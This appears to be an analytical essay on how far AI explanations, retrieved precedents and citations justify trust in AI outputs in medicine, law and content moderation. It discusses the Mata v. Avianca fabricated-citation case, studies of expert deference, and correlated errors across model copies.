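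These figures are very rough. If the 128 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.6, which corresponds to a confidence of 92% to 96% after certification. But the decisions were not independent, because the same eight people judged the same 16 X-rays. The AI was wrong on only eight of those X-rays, so if two or three of its mistakes were unusually easy to spot, the ratio could be much lower on other X-rays. Radiologists might also become less watchful in a hospital where the AI is wrong one time in ten instead of half the time.

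A larger study would narrow the range, but it would also need a different comparison to show what the examples contribute. Folke and colleagues found no reliable difference between certification with the examples and certification without them. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis, and they gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong diagnosis. Much of the 1.8 ratio may therefore come from the radiologists' own reading of the X-rays. If they would have reached the same ratio without an explanation, the explanation adds nothing to the hospital's confidence.

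This is unsurprising given how the program chose its examples. Every set contained two X-rays that the AI had classified correctly and two that it had got wrong, so nobody could tell from the number of mistakes that the AI was unreliable on a particular kind of image. The program also picked examples that would train a simplified copy of the AI to give the same answer as the AI, whether or not that answer was right.

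Such examples are better suited to teaching people to predict the AI's answers, though a radiologist can do that well and still not know which answers are wrong. In another part of the study, participants saw the explanations before the AI's judgement and correctly predicted that judgement for six out of eight X-rays on average.

### Why a familiar explanation can convince an expert

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy improved more when the AI pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it compared the image with prototypes. This points against the view that explanations work best when they resemble an expert's own reasoning, which would predict that radiologists do well with prototypes. The radiologists were also largely unaware that the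 type of explanation had influenced them.

A familiar kind of explanation can be more convincing without being more informative. A good comparison from a colleague is stronger evidence of competence than one from a program that produces a comparison for every output. If a radiologist responds to both the same way, she will accept more of the program's outputs, including more wrong ones.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that without an explanation she accepts 70% of right outputs and 35% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. With a familiar-looking comparison she accepts 90% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, and the ratio falls to 1.5. For a system that is 90% accurate, the outputs she accepts would then be right about 93% of the time instead of 95%. The comparison would still look like a success in a study that measured only how often she accepted outputs.

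Research on other kinds of explanation also shows that medical training doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that gave explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

Experience may still make a difference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that senior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics explored the data to test the model's logic, while junior ones relied more on its summary.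 That comparison rests on recordings of nine senior clinicians and only three junior ones, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Doctors also don't accept every argument that resembles their own. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians from two German hospitals reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a seizure with psychological causes. For each patient, a program wrote three arguments for a diagnosis. The first listed features that supported it, the second described what would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and the third ruled out the alternatives.

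The physicians found the arguments reasonably comprehensible and the lists of supporting features the most plausible, but they mostly said they wouldn't use any of the three types to explain a case to a colleague. Unfamiliarity with the form doesn't explain this, because their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses too. Most often, their explanations described the patient as a typical example of the condition.

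In interviews, the physicians said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, however difficult the case. Their objections fit the view that an expert's justification depends on more than the form of her reasoning, since they wanted information about the system's reliability.

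The study can't show whether the arguments would have improved the physicians' decisions, because in eight of the ten cases all the physicians had chosen the correct diagnosis before they saw the arguments. The program also never cited past patients, so the physicians' reluctance isn't direct evidence about case-based explanation. None of the experiments described here tested practising lawyers, who might react differently to a precedent because they are used to looking for ways to distinguish it.

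### Showing people the evidence

A similar case can also be evidence that people check for themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied evidence and explanations as separate parts of a display. They asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Participants could either use the verdict or decide to do more research.

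All participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
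| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |

The groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants did rate the written explanations as more helpful, at 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the bare verdict.

Participants may have used the explanations partly to save effort. Of those who got no explanation, 83% opened all of the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given written explanations. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less. Because every group had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. It suggests that an explanation adds little for people who can easily check the evidence, at least when the evidence is short and they have up to five minutes for each claim.

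A stored scan with a biopsy result gives a radiologist this kind of evidence, so she has less need for the program's statement that the two lesions are similar.

Evidence can also be misleadingly persuasive. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of the documents' sources, and participants complained that this made the documents hard to trust. Some instead took statistics in a document as a sign of credibility. A radiologist would face the same problem with a stored scan labelled "malignant" if the display didn't show whether the label came from a biopsy or from one doctor's opinion.

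## Language models that cite cases

A lawyer who is given a precedent by a language model can't assume that it exists, unlike a radiologist who is given a stored scan to compare with a new one. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible legal argument contains case names, courts, dates and quotations. A model can generate all of these for a case that doesn't exist.

### Mata v. Avianca

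Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers answered that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), describes how the lawyers found support for their argument that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue the point, and it produced general arguments with no cases. He then asked for case law "in support", for specific holdings and for more cases,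 and ChatGPT generated them. A colleague signed the brief in March 2023 without reading any of the decisions.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support the argument. The judge also searched for them, then ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, one of which cited itself as a precedent. Another was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court decision. It began with a claim over one man's death and went on to another man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. The court's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Its docket number and its place in the law reports belonged to other cases.

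In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of one of the six invented decisions. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He found that the two had acted in bad faith because they stood by the cases after the other side and the court questioned them, and because Schwartz already knew he couldn't find *Varghese*.

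Schwartz explained that the cases had captions, judges' names, detailed facts and analysis that sounded authentic. In a human lawyer's brief, such details are good evidence that a case exists, because few lawyers would risk their careers by inventing them. A language model can generate them as easily for an invented case as for a real one, so by themselves they provide almost no evidence that the case exists (their likelihood ratio is close to 1). Castel could see that the legal analysis in *Varghese* was gibberish, but a better model would leave fewer clues of that kind.

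### Three ways a citation can fail

Some of the cases in Mata's brief were real. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for *Mata*. (He probably counts more than six invented cases because the invented decisions cited others that didn't exist either.) These errors call for different checks:

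| Failure | Example from Castel's order | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese* | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but does not say what the brief claims | *In re Rimstat*, cited on bankruptcy, is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct | Reading the case |
| The case says what the brief claims but does not support the conclusion | In 1993 a lawyer relied on a single decision without disclosing that a higher court had set it aside | Checking what later courts did, and comparing the facts |

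Lawyers misquoted cases and relied on overturned ones long before language models existed. Castel mentions a lawyer whose liberal use of ellipses changed a court's meaning. The main error that language models have added is citing cases that don't exist, which is also the easiest error to detect.

Correcting the obvious errors in a brief can leave subtler ones in place. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants in a dispute over legal fees pointed out invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief in January 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate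 descriptions of the cases.

### Fewer invented cases in 2026

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving invented material by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by then. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many such cases, all things considered. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

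Invented cases still get into court. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed incidents in the UK by late October. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently from an AI response to an internet search. In the United States, Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

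The falling count is fairly good evidence that fewer invented cases are reaching the courts. It is much weaker evidence about misdescribed cases, because an opponent can discover an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the point. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made errors that can look like ordinary legal writing, such as relying on decisions that courts had set aside, conceding points unnecessarily, or dropping strong arguments from earlier filings.

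The count also doesn't give an error rate, since it leaves out the filings in which a model's citations were right. A law firm could estimate the rate for its own research tool by opening a random sample of citations and checking each for the three failures. Even if it found no errors in 100 citations, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval would be about 3.7%. At that rate, if errors were independent, more than half of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one bad citation.

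### How retrieval works

A language model can also search for real cases before it answers. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

1. The user asks a question, and the system turns it into a search query. This may be a set of keywords or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. A search program compares the query with a database of real decisions and returns the closest matches.
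3. The system adds passages from those decisions to the text that the model receives.
4. The model writes an answer that cites the decisions, ideally with links.
5. The user opens the decisions and reads them.

Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free connector that lets AI assistants search its collection of court records in this way. It also has a tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find.

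The search in step 2 prevents most invented citations if the model cites only what the search returned. The model can still misdescribe a real case in step 4, but the lawyer is in a much better position than Schwartz was because she can read the decision herself. If it says what the answer claims, she has good reason to believe that part of the answer without trusting the model, even if the model settled on its answer first and searched for the case afterwards. In Goldman's terms, her justification is direct, whereas Schwartz could only infer from how the excerpts looked that ChatGPT had found real cases.

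This helps only if the system performs a search and the user knows whether it did. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI tool produced citations to nonexistent cases, which ended up in eight court filings. She wrongly believed that the tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its citations.

Someone also has to open the cited case, because a link that nobody opens gives no more justification than an invented citation would. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research on Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of users clicked a link to check the summary against its source, although lawyers have more at stake than people searching the web. An unopened link might even do harm. The same paper cites work by Ding and colleagues in which apparent support for an answer increased people's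 trust even when the content of that support was random.

The database also has to be reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that a court reproduced the text of an invented case in its opinion, and the text then appeared in two legal databases. The publishers later replaced the searchable text with an image and added disclaimers.

### What a checked citation leaves open

Even with a tool that retrieved only real cases and described them accurately, Schwartz would have asked only for cases that supported his client. ChatGPT's first answer included the statement that the time limit depended on the law of the country where the claim was filed. Castel cites real decisions that weigh against this, since courts have generally held that the Convention aims to make the limit uniform. Schwartz could have opened every case on a list of supporting decisions without learning this.

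A search that looks only for supporting cases can establish little about whether a legal claim is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a claim is as likely to be right as wrong. When a lawyer asks for support, the tool finds three real and accurately described cases for 95% of right claims and 80% of wrong ones, because most arguable positions have some support. Finding the three cases raises her confidence from 50% to 54%, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

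Suppose she instead searches for binding decisions against the claim, and would find one for 10% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones. If she finds none, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), and her confidence that the claim is right rises from 50% to 69%. Finding no contrary cases after a serious search can therefore be better evidence than three good citations.

Finding no contrary case is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. A search can miss a case because the database doesn't cover the right court or because the case uses different words from the query. Hicks notes that most American cases go to state courts, while tests of legal AI mostly cover federal courts because federal filings are all in one place. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can show that a higher court has overturned it,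 but may not show an unrelated line of cases that leads to the opposite result.

A lawyer who has the cases for both sides still has to decide which are closer to her client's, and a person representing himself may not be able to do that.

### Written reasoning and deference in medicine

A language model can also sound like an expert reasoning without citing anything. Many recent models generate a chain of thought, intermediate text before the final answer that often reads like someone working through a problem. Users may see it in full, in summary, or not at all. It can improve the answer, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached that answer.

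*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this text encourages doctors to defer to a model for bad reasons. An ordered series of considerations makes the model look able to think, and so able to take over a judgement. That impression alone wouldn't make a doctor defer, since most people can think and we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. She would also have to believe that the model is more accurate or knows more than she does. If she has both impressions, she may let the model's answer replace her own weighing of the evidence.

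She may also infer too much from success on a narrow task. A system that detects pneumonia well could still do badly with rarer diseases. Success on one task is much less reliable evidence of general ability in a model than in a person.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, so its account of how these impressions combine is untested. It cites a study in which some participants saw explanations that conflicted with established medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants deferred to the model, but the explanations they saw were not chains of thought.

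The paper concludes that asking models for reasons to show to users should be actively discouraged. This seems too strong. If the reasons include a laboratory result or a published study, the doctor can look it up, whereas an answer without reasons gives her nothing to check. The objection is much stronger when the reasons only restate the conclusion in medical language.

A reader could check a retrieved case report in this way, but it might not show much. Doctors tend to publish reports about unusual patients. A real, accurately described report can show that a disease sometimes causes a particular combination of symptoms, and a doctor who hadn't considered the disease might order a test for it. But she can't learn from the report how often those symptoms have a more ordinary cause, because few people write up ordinary cases.

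### Deciding new cases by precedent

The evidence is more favourable when the task is to apply a community's standards. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions guide people and language models better than written rules do. Some participants decided whether a Reddit comment should stay up, and others rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the relevant community or group had decided.

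With written rules, participants read the community's guidelines or the rating instructions and then decided. With precedents, the procedure had three steps:

1. A program retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one.
2. The participant marked each as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The decisions in the selected precedents determined the answer.

The researchers recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 online workers who had seen toxic content, some of whom had also been targets of it. They ran the same comparison with a language model in place of the participants. The table shows how much more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points.

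| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen it but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit community on coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit community on games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit community AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but they seem to depend on step 3. After reviewing the cases, participants also gave a final decision, which they could make however they liked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. So looking at similar cases may have done little for people who could then decide as they wished. But a significant gain in one condition and not in the other doesn't prove that the two conditions differ. The pattern was reversed in the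 AmItheAsshole community, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules.

Chen and Zhang simulated smaller searches and found that results were erratic with very few cases, so a single similar case was not a dependable guide. Accuracy levelled off at three to five retrieved cases for some groups but was still improving at ten for the games community. The search retrieved the nearest cases whatever their outcome, so participants could see decisions on both sides, unlike a lawyer who asks only for supporting cases.

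Precedents may suit this task better than they suit diagnosis because past decisions partly determine the right answer. Suppose the moderators of a games forum have always removed advertisements for private chat groups, although the written rules don't mention them. Those removals help predict what the moderators will do next, and they also help establish the forum's rule. In diagnosis, earlier decisions have no effect on whether the next lesion is benign.

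If a model outputs "remove" and cites several earlier removals that really are similar, a platform therefore has a better reason to accept the output than a clinic has to accept a diagnosis supported by several similar lesions. But past decisions only partly determine the right answer. The moderators can change their policy, and their past removals may have been consistent but unfair. The experiment measured agreement with earlier decisions, so a method that reproduced the moderators' prejudices would have scored well.

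### Alignment compared with jurisprudence

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) extends the comparison with law to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Legal theorists ask how judges should decide cases that no lawmaker foresaw, and alignment researchers ask a similar question about AI systems. Both fields can guide later decisions with general principles or with examples. Caputo compares principles such as "be fair" to a judge's reliance on justice and fairness, and sets of example cases to courts' reasoning by analogy.

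Nobody can be sure how a model will interpret a principle like "be fair" in a new situation. Examples make the meaning of "fair" more definite. They also let people agree on a result without agreeing on the reason for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For instance, people might agree that an AI system should answer a child differently from an adult, some because children are easier to harm and others because parents should decide.

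Caputo also likens a model's training data to precedent. This comparison is less convincing, because most of that text comes from people with no authority over what the model should do. It works better for cases that people have chosen and judged in order to guide a model. Researchers at the University of Washington, who now collaborate with Caputo, have proposed building a collection of such cases. Experts would name the facts that matter, such as a user's age. A language model would then generate variations of each case, and members of the public would judge how an AI system should respond to them.

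The collection still has to show which similarities matter. Sunstein points out that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways. Caputo objects that experts who choose the relevant facts at the start exclude what other groups might consider important, and suggests that the public should deliberate about these choices too. When a court draws the wrong analogy from its precedents, a legislature can often pass a law to correct it, and the court's published reasons show where the error is. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, participants marked a case as a precedent without saying why, so a community that disagreed with the result would know which cases led to it but not which similarity made them relevant.

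## The proposal to hold AI to the standard of human experts

Participants in Chen and Zhang's experiment could mark a case as a precedent without saying why. Doctors and judges usually give reasons, but these may not be what led them to their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that critics demand too much when they insist on seeing how an AI system reaches its outputs. They argue that if human experts only have to give reasons, it should be enough for an AI system to give reasons of the same kind.

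### The argument against a double standard

One of their targets is a 2018 report by a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Nobody requires a judge to describe what happened in her brain. In outline, the argument is:

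1. Human decisions are no more transparent than those of AI systems.
2. We accept human decisions when people give ordinary reasons for them.
3. Nothing about AI justifies a stricter standard of transparency.
4. So ordinary reasons should be enough for AI systems too.

Zerilli and colleagues describe ordinary reasons using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by how a thing's parts work together, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her beliefs and desires explain this well, and a description of her neurons would be useless. Zerilli and colleagues think judges' reasons have the same form as Mary's. For AI, they recommend the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues tested, including the case-based style, but they think a list of influential factors, or of changes that would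 reverse the decision, is closer to a judge's reasons.

For high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical screening, the proposal calls for both certification and regular performance checks, whether a person or an AI makes the decision. It doesn't treat offering reasons as enough to make a system trustworthy. It also leaves room for a stricter standard, which would probably be justified for AI that was much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

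### Reasons supplied after the fact

The best-known evidence for step 1 comes from experiments on "choice blindness" by Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

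Zerilli and colleagues point out that judges may also decide which outcome is fair first, then search the precedents until they find one that gives some justification for it, much as Prakken and Ratsma's program does for a classifier's output. They also cite a review that found judges about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial publicity, an influence no judge would list among her reasons.

But people are sometimes right about their own reasons. Researchers can test this in doctors by giving them many descriptions of patients, inferring from their decisions which facts influenced them, and comparing these with the facts they say they used. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, by Evans, Harries and colleagues, describes such a test with 130 imaginary patients and 13 facts that might affect the decision to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. In another study of cholesterol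 treatment, *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients*, most doctors relied on two or three of eight facts, and their insight into their own strategies was good. One in four ignored coronary heart disease, although the guidelines said that every patient with it should receive drugs, so these doctors could have given a faithful explanation of a bad decision.

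In *Transparency of AI Systems and Human Judgement*, Vojko Strahovnik accepts that a double standard would need a justification, but thinks the argument underestimates human transparency. He holds that experts respond to many reasons they don't consciously represent when they decide, and that when asked, they can spell out some of these reasons rather than make them up. This seems right for a radiologist who recognises a cancer at a glance and then points to the spikes, but it is less plausible for the residents who misread an ECG because the patient was a banker.

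Even a judge who knows her reasons may not give all of them. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, and that a rational response to this uncertainty won't usually produce the kind of explanation people demand of machines. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that the law favours a landlord, but thinks wrongly evicting a family would be much worse than wrongly letting them stay. She might rule for the family. If her opinion gives only the legal arguments for the family, it omits the comparison of harms that decided the case, although she has done nothing improper.

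Step 1 is therefore plausible for many decisions, though the evidence doesn't show that humans and AI systems are equally opaque in general. It also matters to a deployer whether a reason is good. A laboratory result supports a diagnosis even if the doctor made the diagnosis on a hunch and looked up the result afterwards.

### Does it matter what the opacity hides?

Hill argues that equal opacity doesn't justify treating human and AI decisions the same way. He says we tolerate opaque human decisions because we know roughly what kind of process produces them. His most extreme example is an AI system that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do, however little we understood her brain. A more ordinary worry is that an AI system could discriminate in new ways while auditors look only for the prejudices they know from people.

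He also asks us to imagine new kinds of humans who changed as quickly as AI systems do, came from equally varied environments, and might be indifferent to our concerns. We shouldn't entrust decisions to them either, even if they gave excellent reasons. If that's right, demanding more transparency from AI isn't a prejudice against machines.

Human decisions are less stable than Hill's argument might suggest. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami sent more than 80 magistrates 27 hypothetical bail cases, along with copies of seven of them in which only the name differed. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reports that only a third of the magistrates were consistent, though they were highly confident in their decisions. Hill, however, is concerned with errors that nobody has thought to plan for. A court that knows magistrates are inconsistent about bail can plan for it, for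 example by allowing appeals.

Other philosophers defend a stricter standard because people design AI systems. In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. In terms of beliefs and desires, the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this. That explanation leaves out the design fault. The software relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Engineers can inspect and change software in a way that nobody can change a pilot's brain, so on this view they are more responsible for what it does and should by default explain more fully how it works.

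The argument applies to case-based explanations because a clinic can't interpret a result of seven malignant lesions out of ten without knowing how the developers filled the archive.

The same philosophers add that some AI systems may have no ordinary reasons to report. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No everyday belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Another program could supply an approximation in everyday words, but nobody could confirm that it was faithful. The philosophers conclude that only an explanation of the design is left. This is a weaker argument for a deployer, because a hospital that had the complete formula still wouldn't know whether the answer was right. Zerilli and colleagues could also reply that radiologists can't put every visual impression into words.

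Uwe Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, stresses the similarities between human and AI opacity, and denies that opaque AI prevents scientists from taking appropriate responsibility for its use. But he has also argued that humans sometimes have an advantage, because giving a reason can lead them to act on it later. When a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, she commits herself to that criterion. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will object. She therefore has an incentive to apply the criterion in future decisions, even if it wasn't her real reason for this one. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, participants who had defended the wrong face kept choosing it later.

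A separate program that explains an opaque model has no such influence on the model. If it attributes a prediction of reoffending to a defendant's age when the model used ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a person corrects it. The difference may be smaller for a language model whose input includes its earlier explanation, since that text can affect its next answer.

Mindshaping makes experts more predictable, which helps a patient or defendant who wants to challenge a decision, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The participants who stuck to the wrong face were consistent with a choice they had never made, and a doctor who commits herself to a bad reason may repeat her mistake.

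The comparison with human brains doesn't excuse secrecy either. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) discusses companies that deliberately keep their systems opaque, citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game them. Although a doctor can't disclose how her brain works, a developer can tell a clinic where the system's stored cases came from.

### Fairness to machines and reasons for belief

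One could conclude from the studies of expert error either that AI does not need to do better than doctors and lawyers, since we already rely on them, or that expert practice is the wrong benchmark.

The first conclusion is about fairness. A hospital that accepts a doctor's unaided judgement but rejects an equally accurate system because it is opaque may be treating like cases differently. But removing this inconsistency gives the hospital no new reason to believe the system's output. At Harvard's teaching hospitals, 11 of 60 doctors and students correctly interpreted a positive test result. An AI system that answered 18% of such questions correctly would meet their standard, but any given answer would probably be wrong.

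Zerilli and colleagues place their standard within practical reason, which concerns the justification of action, and distinguish it from epistemic reason, which concerns the justification of belief. A clinic that asks whether a lesion is malignant needs justification for a belief. Their argument can show that it is unfair to demand more explanation from a machine than from a doctor without showing whether either is right about the lesion.

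People affected by a decision may be entitled to more than accuracy. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe them duties of consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) attributes the need for explanation to the people who use AI, who have to explain the decisions they base on it. By this standard, a clinic whose system gives reasons as doctors do still has to explain why it relied on the system.

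The second conclusion is right about the form of expert reasoning. If doctors neglect base rates when they reason from similar patients, a display that encourages the same reasoning reproduces one of their weaknesses. Expert accuracy is still a useful benchmark for choosing between an expert and a system. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and a system is right 85% of the time, a clinic has a reason to prefer the system, other things being equal, though it should still expect 15% of the system's outputs to be wrong.

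In law, people can dispute how to compare the accuracy of humans and machines. Cox criticises the argument that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, for assuming that we know what "better" means. Someone usually has to define a machine's objective before it is built. If lawyers are unsure what a fair criminal sentence is, a machine's high score on one definition of fairness may not settle whether its sentences are better.

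Humans and machines can also share a standard that doesn't come from expert habits. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks rules for classifying genetic variants. For example, it would reject a rule that is described as using evidence about one variant but actually uses evidence about a whole gene. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the rule, though a rule that passes may still classify a variant wrongly.

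### A thousand doctors and one model

Doctors and an AI model can also be equally accurate but differ in how their errors are distributed. Suppose each of a thousand clinics sees one patient with the same unusual combination of symptoms. In the first scenario, each clinic has its own doctor, who has a 10% chance of misdiagnosing the patient, independently of the other doctors. In the second, all the clinics use one model, which misdiagnoses about 10% of such combinations and always gives the same answer to the same symptoms.

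| | Independent doctors | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong diagnoses | 100 | 100 |
| Likely number for this combination | 81 to 119 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Chance that two clinics are both wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that most of three clinics are wrong | 2.8% | 10% |

A patient misdiagnosed by one doctor has a 90% chance of getting the right diagnosis from a second, but a patient misdiagnosed by the model will get the same wrong diagnosis at every clinic that uses it, and may take the agreement as confirmation. The error is also harder to discover because the clinics' records all agree. Once somebody finds it, though, a single update could correct it everywhere, whereas a thousand doctors would each have to learn to avoid it.

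Zerilli and colleagues answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people by noting that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country too, and that higher stakes call for more scrutiny whether a human or a machine decides. This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard. It also implies that a model used in a thousand clinics should face more scrutiny than any one of the doctors it replaces. A national treatment guideline would be a better comparison than an individual doctor, because a mistake in it would also recur wherever doctors followed it.

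Real doctors don't err independently. Of the 49 people who got the Harvard question wrong, 27 gave the same answer of 95%. Doctors also copy one another. *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making* describes an experiment in which 475 general practitioners considered hypothetical patients who might want sleeping tablets or antibiotics. The practitioners were more inclined to depart from best-practice guidelines when a specialist had made a similar recommendation.

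Copies of a model don't always give identical answers either, because many models generate their output partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far language models' errors coincided on 50 forecasting questions. Between runs of the same model, the average correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the runs are always right and wrong together. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally reliable:

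effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.68, this gives about 1.4. The same formula shows how quickly shared error reduces the value of numbers:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number among 10 | Effective number among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

If doctors' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand doctors would be equivalent to about ten independent ones. That is far fewer than the example assumed, but still several times the equivalent number for a thousand copies of the model. The 0.1 is invented and the 0.68 comes from forecasting, so a clinic can't use either figure to determine how its own doctors and diagnostic system compare.

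Clinics could try to restore some independence by buying different models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of suppliers is a poor guide to independence, because models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that the degree of excess agreement depends on the questions asked and the definition of independence. For example, people who have never met will often give the same wrong answer if it is tempting. A clinic can avoid part of this dispute by collecting cases its model got wrong and measuring how often a proposed second opinion corrects them.

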